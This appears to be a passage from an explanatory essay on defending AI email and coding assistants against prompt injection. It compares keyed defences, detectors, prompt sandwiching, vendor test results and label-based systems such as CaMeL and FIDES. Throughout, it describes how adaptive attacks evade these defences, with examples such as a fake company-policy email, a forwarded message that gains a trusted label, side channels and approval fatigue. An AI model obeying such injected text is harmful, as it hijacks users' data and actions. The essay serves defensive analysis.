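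Their strongest attack without the key left LINAC's accuracy at 35% under one limit on the size of the changes and 61% under the other. The key seems to have provided some protection. But the first estimate for the test that ended at 35%, using images prepared on an ordinary undefended classifier, had been 82%. More than half of the apparent robustness disappeared as the researchers tried stronger attacks, and they do not claim that LINAC is robust. When they replaced the keyed step with their trained component and attacked that combination directly, its accuracy was 0%. The classifier behind the key was still vulnerable, so the protection depended on how well the key hid it.

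A classifier's security could still rest on hard computation. Rusu and colleagues cite theoretical work by Garg and colleagues (2020), who argue that robust learning could rely on it even if there are harmful images that an attacker with unlimited computing power would find. Building such a classifier for real images was still an open problem in 2022. Adding a key to the design doesn't solve that problem, just as putting a key in a prompt doesn't make a language model's decision depend on the key.

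### What secrecy is worth

Secrecy can still help the defender. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) measured how much it helps in one setting, where attackers couldn't query the target classifier. The attackers instead altered images using a substitute model and hoped that the images would also fool the target. Across nine attacks and 181 models, attackers generally did better when both the substitute and the target, or neither, had been trained or adapted to resist such attacks.

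The researchers then treated the choice as a game. If the defender keeps secret whether the model is defended, neither side knows the other's choice when making its own. If the defender reveals it, the attacker can pick the matching substitute. The researchers compared the two cases for each attack on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Revealing the choice helped the attacker in 11 of the 18 comparisons, by 0.02 to 1.04 percentage points.

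Secrecy has a real benefit, but it is tiny next to that of the defence itself. With one of the stronger attacks on ImageNet, secrecy reduced the share of wrong labels by 0.34 percentage points. Defending the model reduced that share from 58.2% to 36.4%, even when the attacker knew the defender's choice. On CIFAR-10, disclosure didn't help the same attack, while defending the model reduced the share from 85.6% to 29.5%. However, the attacker in this study learned only one fact, so the figures don't show how much an attacker would gain from knowing the details of a defence.

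The benefit also came from randomising rather than from hiding the policy. The best strategy was sometimes to use an undefended model at random, about 22% of the time in the ImageNet example, but Fenaux and colleagues assumed that an open defender had to announce one definite choice. A defender who published the probabilities and hid only each random choice would lose nothing, by a standard result for games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. This arrangement follows Kerckhoffs's principle, since the method is public and the only secret is small and fresh.

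Secrets can also stop attackers from copying one another. *Sitatapatra* (2019) builds different keys into different copies of an image classifier so that an adversarial image made for one copy doesn't work on another. Because an individual key for every cheap device would cost too much, it suggests that a manufacturer train its devices in several dozen families, each with its own key, as some makers of pay-TV smartcards did. An attacker can still defeat one family but has to repeat the work for the next.

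An email provider could similarly give each customer's assistant a differently worded test. An injection that depended on the exact wording would work on only some of the assistants, but one that described the test loosely or ignored it would still work on all of them.

Secrecy is most useful against attackers who have few attempts. Suppose a hidden test lowers the success rate of a single email from 10% to 2%. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who can send five emails has a 10% chance of getting through at least once, instead of 41%. An attacker who can send 200 still has a 98% chance, so the secret hardly helps. The test may well be worth having against someone who wants to reach one particular executive and fears that a second strange email would expose him, but it's worth much less against someone who sends the same injection to thousands of inboxes and needs only a few to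 work.

Rando and colleagues report the more general view that several imperfect measures together might protect well enough in practice, even if nobody can prove anything about them. This is reasonable when a failure does little harm and the operator can fix it. But the measures have to fail independently, and hidden tests often don't, because a conditional injection that detects one can often detect another.

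### A secret that protects the user's task

*SecInfer* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) benefits from a secret, but its main security claim does not depend on it. The model answers the same request five times, each time with a system prompt drawn at random from a small set. The prompts encourage different ways of reasoning, so that at least one answer may escape the injection. A final step chooses the answer that best fits the user's request. For free-form answers, this step groups similar ones and has another model pick from the groups.

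Two of the adaptive attacks differed only in what the attacker knew. Both searched for a single string that would make the model follow the injection under many system prompts. One attacker used the real prompts, and the other used substitutes because the real ones were confidential. The table gives the range of scores across six user tasks on Llama-3.1-8B. Each task has its own measure of quality, scored from 0 to 1.

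| Situation | Score on the user's task | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.29–0.86 | – |
| Attacker doesn't know the prompts | 0.19–0.52 | 0–3% |
| Attacker knows the prompts | 0.01–0.12 | 0–6% |

Keeping the prompts secret had a large effect on whether the user got a useful answer, but little effect on whether the attacker got the answer he wanted. In the inbox example, an attacker who knew the prompts could usually ruin the summary but would seldom control what it said. If the prompts leak, the service gets worse, but the defence still mostly stops the attacker from getting the model to do his task.

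The 6% is only a lower limit on S. Both attacks used GCG, the type of search that missed most of DataSentinel's weakness, and a person or a language model writing ordinary sentences might do better. SecInfer also has a weakness unrelated to its prompts. When the attacker's task was of the same type as the user's, such as judging the sentiment of a review, SecInfer lowered the attack success rate only from 90% to 79%. The false answer then looks like a proper answer to the user's request, so the final step has no basis for rejecting it.

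The defence also depends on keeping the wording of its prompts secret. The paper prints the five it used, so a company would have to write its own, keep them out of the model's replies and test any replacements.

### Testing a defence that has a secret

The SecInfer comparison is a good model for other evaluations. The researchers first measure how often the attacker succeeds when he knows everything, including the current secret, and then repeat the test with the secret hidden. The difference between the two success rates shows how much protection the secret adds. The first rate is the one to use in deciding whether the system is safe to deploy.

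Many evaluations use a fixed set of attacks written before the defence existed. These tests measure how well the defence resists an ignorant attacker, even if the paper says that its attacker knows the design. Against MELON on Llama-3.3-70B, the fixed attack succeeded 23% of the time, while a search with full knowledge of the defence succeeded 95% of the time. The search also used more effort and feedback, so knowledge doesn't explain the whole gap. But a developer who published only the 23% figure would have badly misled customers about the risk.

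Image researchers made the same mistake for years. Fenaux and colleagues found that earlier benchmarks used only attacks prepared on undefended substitute models. On CIFAR-10, the best of these attacks raised a defended model's error rate by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 17.2 points when the substitute was also defended.

Secrecy can also prevent people from finding a defence's flaws before an attacker does. Nasr and colleagues observe that a defence that stops almost every attack in a public benchmark often gives way more easily than most when someone designs a new attack. They recommend that companies give human testers the details of every defence in the system, and that researchers release their defences in a form outsiders can easily attack. A company can follow this advice and still keep the keys and wording of its live system secret, because testers can work on a copy that uses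 different ones.

For the inbox, the decision depends mainly on what the assistant can do. If it can only write summaries, a fresh random marker adds almost no overhead and may stop some injections from spoiling them. If it can also send email, the developer should assume that some injections will get past the marker, and decide which messages the software will let the assistant send when that happens.

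## Defences that need no secret, and which of them hold

A defence can be weak even if it doesn't rely on a secret. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences in 2025, ten of which used no secret. Adaptive attacks defeated most of those ten about as thoroughly as they defeated DataSentinel and MELON, the two that relied on one.

### Trained models and detectors

MetaSecAlign, the version of Llama trained to resist injections, relies on no secret. Its developers had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but an automated search for attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues say such models fail because developers generate the training attacks by a few set methods, and the model learns to resist only those. Researchers working on image models had already found that this kind of training fails against new attacks. Madry and colleagues trained on freshly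 generated attacks, which helped, but only against attacks of the same general kind.

Four of the other defences are detectors that block any text that looks like an attack. Three of these, PromptGuard, PIGuard and a detector from the company Protect AI, are small language models trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. The fourth, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary. With Gemini-2.5 Pro as the assistant's model, the search succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard and more than 90% of the time against each of the other three. The attacker saw each detector's verdict and confidence score after every attempt, which few real attackers would. But human contestants also got 123 injections past the strictest configuration.

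One of the successful texts shows why a better classifier might not help much. It described a supposed new company policy that required the assistant to delete a tracking file whenever it rescheduled a meeting. The text contained no instruction to ignore the user, and honest emails often describe office procedures. A detector strict enough to block it would also block many of those emails, and these detectors already raised more false alarms than the other defences. Nasr and colleagues still consider the detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers because they are easy to add.

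Prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, also needs no secret. The search beat it more than 95% of the time, and contestants beat it 178 times. In one case, the attacker presented his steps as a check the assistant had to complete before doing what the user wanted, so repeating the user's request did nothing to discredit them.

### How much of the failure comes from secrecy

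In the earlier results for MELON, knowing the defence's design raised the search's success rate from 76% to 95%. By a rough estimate, perfect secrecy would therefore have stopped about a fifth of the successful attacks. For DataSentinel, the share was only about one in twenty.

The remaining failures have the same cause as those of the defences without secrets. In each case, a model reads the attacker's text, and the attack fails only if the model judges that text correctly, whether it has to recognise an injection, ignore one, or repeat a key despite one. The attacker can keep rewriting the text until the model misjudges it. Most of the failure under strong attack seems to come from trusting a model's judgement, and a smaller part from the secret, at least when the attacker gets feedback, though the benchmarks differed too much to measure the shares exactly.

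### What the newest models resist

Leading developers now test their models against much stronger attacks than the fixed ones of 2024. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that the company trained through self-play and uses to make its other models more robust. OpenAI built it partly because its latest models had saturated the common tests. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks worked on GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026. In OpenAI's indirect tests, 3.77% of attacks worked. According to Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol was 97.13% robust to indirect attacks, which means that just under 3% worked.

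Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives more detail about the attackers. The safeguards in the last column are probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In the browser test, the safeguards also include a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | How the attacks were made | Attempts per scenario | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
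|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Attacker trained on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models | 200 | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%, 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Longer training on more varied attacks, same scenarios | 200 | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| Using a computer through its screen | Attacker optimised on the test scenarios | 200 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 |
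| Browser | Attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | 2.64%, 10 of 110 | 0%, 0 of 110 |

In the first three tests, the attacker had practised on the test tasks, so he knew more than a real attacker usually would. Anthropic calls this deliberately permissive and notes that repeated attempts raise the risk of detection. But the attackers also knew less than they might have, since the first coding attacker had trained on earlier Claude models and the card reports no attacker trained to get past the probes. The figures therefore don't describe an all-knowing attacker, and the rates with safeguards could be higher against one.

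The browser test recorded no successful attacks in 1,100 attempts, but those attempts covered only 110 scenarios. If success depends mostly on the scenario, the effective sample size is closer to 110 than to 1,100. Zero successes in 110 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.7%, and that bound applies only to attacks like the ones in the test.

Attack success rates vary widely between tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack on Claude Opus 5 had worked in 129 browser scenarios. The stronger coding attacker succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts against the same model without probes. With probes, 18.21% of attempts succeeded, including at least one in every scenario. Only 19.47% succeeded against the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 without probes, so a more capable model isn't necessarily more resistant.

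When a classifier suspects that a request to Fable 5.1 involves hacking, the software passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the coding results, all the stronger attacker's successful attacks came through that older model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a breach. Fable 5.1 may be very resistant, or the classifier may have diverted the more dangerous attacks. In either case, an attacker who knew about this safeguard against hacking could try to trigger it on purpose to reach a model that is easier to attack with prompt injection.

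More attempts generally help the attacker, though less than they would if each attempt were independent. Citing the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reported that 17.8% of single attempts succeeded in a test where the model used a computer through its screen. With 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Independent attempts would have reached 98% after only 20. The rate was evidently lower because attacks succeeded quickly in some scenarios and never in others.

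In a broader test with fixed attacks, Fable 5.1 did best of all the models. The security company Gray Swan chose 1,804 attacks from public contests, picking ones that had worked on several models. An attacker with 15 tries succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer. For most of the other models, the rate was between 24% and 53%. Anthropic leaves out models that the contestants had attacked directly, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse.

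Current models are therefore much harder to hijack than those of 2025, and their resistance doesn't depend on a secret. But each of these rates is only a lower limit on the best possible attack's success rate, and the stronger coding attacker raised some of them severalfold.

### CaMeL: writing the plan before reading the emails

A code-enforced control is a restriction that ordinary software applies whatever the model outputs. The simplest one for the inbox is to give the assistant no tool for sending email, but that makes the assistant less useful. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, propose CaMeL, which keeps the tool but restricts how untrusted text can influence its use. Five of them later worked on the attacks against the twelve defences.

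CaMeL builds on a pattern that Willison suggested in 2023, with one model that can use tools but never reads untrusted text and another that reads untrusted text but has no tools. Suppose the user asks for a summary of her ten latest emails, with a copy to Dana, whose address she types in. CaMeL then works like this:

1. The planning model reads the user's request and the list of tools, but no emails. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which fetches the emails, obtains a summary and sends it to Dana's address.
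2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. When the program needs the summary, the interpreter gives the emails to the second model, which has no tools. This quarantined model must return a value of the type that the program asks for. The planning model doesn't see the value.
4. The interpreter attaches labels to every value, which record where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from several others inherits the restrictions of all of them.
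5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a piece of code that checks the labels on the call's arguments. If the check fails, it blocks the call or asks the user.

If the quarantined model can't find what the program needs, it can report only that the information is missing. An error message in its own words would let the attacker address the planning model.

Suppose the attacker knows everything, including both prompts, the program, the labels and the policies. He writes an email telling any model that reads it to forward the user's messages to him. The quarantined model may try to obey, but it has no tool for sending email, and whatever it writes becomes the summary. The interpreter then runs the next line of the program, which sends that summary to Dana. The first step stopped the attack, because the planning model chose all the calls before the software fetched the email.

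A fixed plan doesn't stop every attack. The user might ask the assistant to send the budget report to whoever requested it in the latest email, so the program has to take the address from that email. An attacker can then write an email that requests the report and gives his own address, and receive the report without adding a tool call to the plan. The last step stops this attack, because the label shows that the address came from text an outsider could have written, and a suitable policy refuses to send a private document to such an address without the user's approval.

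CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add a tool call to the program and that a call runs only if its labels satisfy the policy. The guarantee holds even if the attacker controls the quarantined model completely. It assumes that the user's request is genuine, that the tools label their results correctly, and that the interpreter has no exploitable bugs. The policies also have to express what the user would want, which no proof can establish.

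With these protections, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo (67% in an early version of the paper), compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens as ordinary tool use. A detector that misses few attacks would use fewer tokens and interfere with fewer tasks, but its success rate could change with the next attack, whereas CaMeL's guarantee follows from how the software works.

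### FIDES: labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a related system from Microsoft. FIDES plans one step at a time instead of writing a whole program at the start, and uses labels to decide what the planning model may see and do. Its threat model treats the agent's prompts and tool descriptions as public, so the defence does not rely on a secret.

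Every piece of data has two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from untrusted data is untrusted. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data. If Ana, Ben and Cho may read one document and Ben, Cho and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cho may read a text that draws on both.

Ordinary software checks these labels before each tool call. Costa and colleagues give two basic rules:

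- A call with consequences, such as sending an email, may run only if the model chose the call and its arguments from trusted data.
- A call that sends information may run only if everyone who will receive it is allowed to read it.

An ordinary agent could do very little under the first rule. Once it had read one outside email, the whole conversation would count as untrusted, and the software would block every email the agent then tried to send. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables and showing the planning model only the variables' names. Results that wouldn't change the conversation's label stay visible, so the model can plan with them.

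For the inbox, FIDES puts the ten emails in a variable. The planning model calls a quarantined model to summarise them and receives the name of a second variable, which holds the summary. It then passes Dana's address and that name to the email tool, and software replaces the name with the summary. A developer can relax the first rule for the body of a message while still requiring a trusted recipient, so the email to Dana goes out even though its text came from untrusted sources.

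The all-knowing attacker can again control the summary but can't add a recipient. The planning model might also open the emails itself, because the task seems to require it. The attacker's text would then reach that model and could cause it to propose an email to the attacker's address. By then the conversation would be labelled untrusted, so the software's policy check would block the call.

The second rule covers a case that the relaxed first rule allows. Suppose Dana is the attacker, and the user has asked for the summary to be sent to her. She writes an email that makes the quarantined model copy a confidential message into the summary. If Dana isn't allowed to read that message, she isn't on the summary's list of readers either, so the software won't send it to her. Even without the attack, it would refuse to send her a summary of the same ten emails, because the label records which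 data went into a text, not how much of that data the text reveals.

Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy for this kind of tracking. Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of everything the tools have stored, which differ only in their confidential parts. Let g be the combined effect of a particular sequence of tool calls. Then

if d₁ and d₂ have the same public data, so do g(d₁) and g(d₂)

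The calls therefore never copy confidential data into public places. The proof assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same input, which real models often don't. It also doesn't cover which sequence of calls the agent chooses, and that choice can reveal information.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo. Without the policy checks, attacks got through on every design tested, including FIDES, so hiding text in variables was not enough. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent on GPT-4o. On OpenAI's o1 reasoning model, it completed 16% more, which brought it close to the result for a human making the choices. Without any checks, FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic agent because of its extra machinery.

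AgentDojo is a weak test of either system's security, because its attacks are fixed and neither system's guarantee depends on how persuasive an attack is. An attacker would do better to look for a mistake in the labels or policies. The benchmark is a better measure of how much useful work the restrictions still allow.

### Newer designs and products

An agent that operates a computer through its screen is difficult to protect this way, because what it should click depends on what it sees. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Hanna Foerster and colleagues (2026) have a planning model write a complete plan in advance, with branches for the situations it expects. On OSWorld, a set of everyday computer tasks, this approach kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Text on the screen can't add actions to the plan, but a misleading button or dialogue box can still send the agent down the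 wrong branch, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering.

Some products already have simpler controls of this type. In December 2025, Google described limits on which websites Chrome's agent can read from or act on during a task. Software enforces the limits, and a model that doesn't see web page content helps decide which sites belong to the task. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting from February 2026, disables some tools and restricts browsing to stored copies of pages, so that a hijacked conversation can't send data to a live website. These restrictions make ChatGPT less useful, and OpenAI intended the mode for a small group of users at high risk.

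Claude Code relies more on models. In auto mode, now its default, probes inspect incoming data and a classifier inspects outgoing tool calls. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both layers independently. If each layer independently missed 10% of attacks, both would miss only 1%. But an attack that sounds like a normal part of the user's task may be hard for both to recognise, and Nasr and colleagues found that their adaptive attacks also got past several detectors at once. Like CaMeL, auto mode controls actions, but a model decides which ones to block, so its success rate can only be measured.

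### What code can't stop

The attacker's knowledge doesn't enlarge the set of actions that CaMeL or FIDES permits, but it can help him find the most harmful action in that set. How much he gains from learning more depends on which of the defences' limitations he exploits.

An attacker who only wants to plant false information gains fairly little. Both systems let an untrusted email determine the summary, because the user asked for her untrusted emails to be summarised. The attacker can therefore tell her that a meeting has moved or that her boss wants an invoice paid. Knowing her business makes the lie more convincing, but he could have told it in an ordinary email. People may trust the assistant's summary more than a stranger's message, and no label can show that the summary is false.

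Knowledge of the plan matters more when the plan has branches. If the program uses the quarantined model to check whether any email is urgent and texts the user if so, the attacker can control the answer. FIDES limits this influence by restricting the form of the reply. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, and a choice from n options carries log₂ n bits. A developer may then allow an untrusted yes or no to influence a consequential action. Ten such answers can produce at most 1,024 combinations, but an attacker who knows the program can work out which one does the most damage without guessing. The developer should therefore ensure that even the worst branch is acceptable.

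Other tasks have no useful plan until somebody reads the untrusted text. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if one sequence of calls and one final response would solve it whatever the data contained. Sending the latest three emails to a colleague can be data independent, because the software can pass them along without anyone reading them. Completing the jobs on a to-do list is not, because the agent has to find out what the jobs are. If outsiders can add to the list, a strict policy stops the agent from acting on it. The agent loses the same usefulness however much the attacker knows. Developers may be tempted to loosen the policy, and the attacker can exploit whatever they allow.

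Mistakes in labels and policies are a much better target for an attacker who has studied the system. Suppose the email tool marks every message from a colleague as trusted. If a colleague forwards the attacker's email, the attacker's words enter the planning model's conversation with a trusted label, and the software allows the calls that follow. An attacker who has read the policy could see this flaw at once, though he might never discover it otherwise. A code-enforced control with such a flaw resembles a defence that relies on a secret, because it protects the user only until an attacker notices the mistake. But developers can publish the policies, let outsiders look for mistakes and correct each one permanently, whereas an attack that exploits a model's judgement can usually be reworded in countless ways.

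Side channels can also become more dangerous as the attacker learns more. Suppose the agent visits a public web page only if a confidential email mentions a merger. The page's owner learns about the merger from the visit, even though the agent never sends him any of the email's text. Explicit secrecy doesn't rule out this leak, or leaks through timing and the size of network messages. To exploit such a leak, the attacker has to be able to observe the agent's visible actions and know what each one means.

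Ruling out every such leak would require a stronger property called non-interference. For the inbox, that would essentially mean the assistant could send nothing to an outsider after reading a confidential email. Costa and colleagues accept the weaker property because the stronger one would prevent too much legitimate work. CaMeL has a stricter mode in which everything inside a branch inherits the label of the branch's condition. This prevents some of these leaks, but the interpreter also refuses more calls or asks the user about them.

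Frequent approval requests create the same weakness as approval by phone, because a user who approves twenty harmless emails a day may stop reading the requests. An attacker who knows which calls require approval can make his call look like the ones she always accepts. Developers can reduce the number of requests by letting routine actions, such as replies to people already in a conversation, run without approval. But replies to an attacker in that conversation would then need no approval either.
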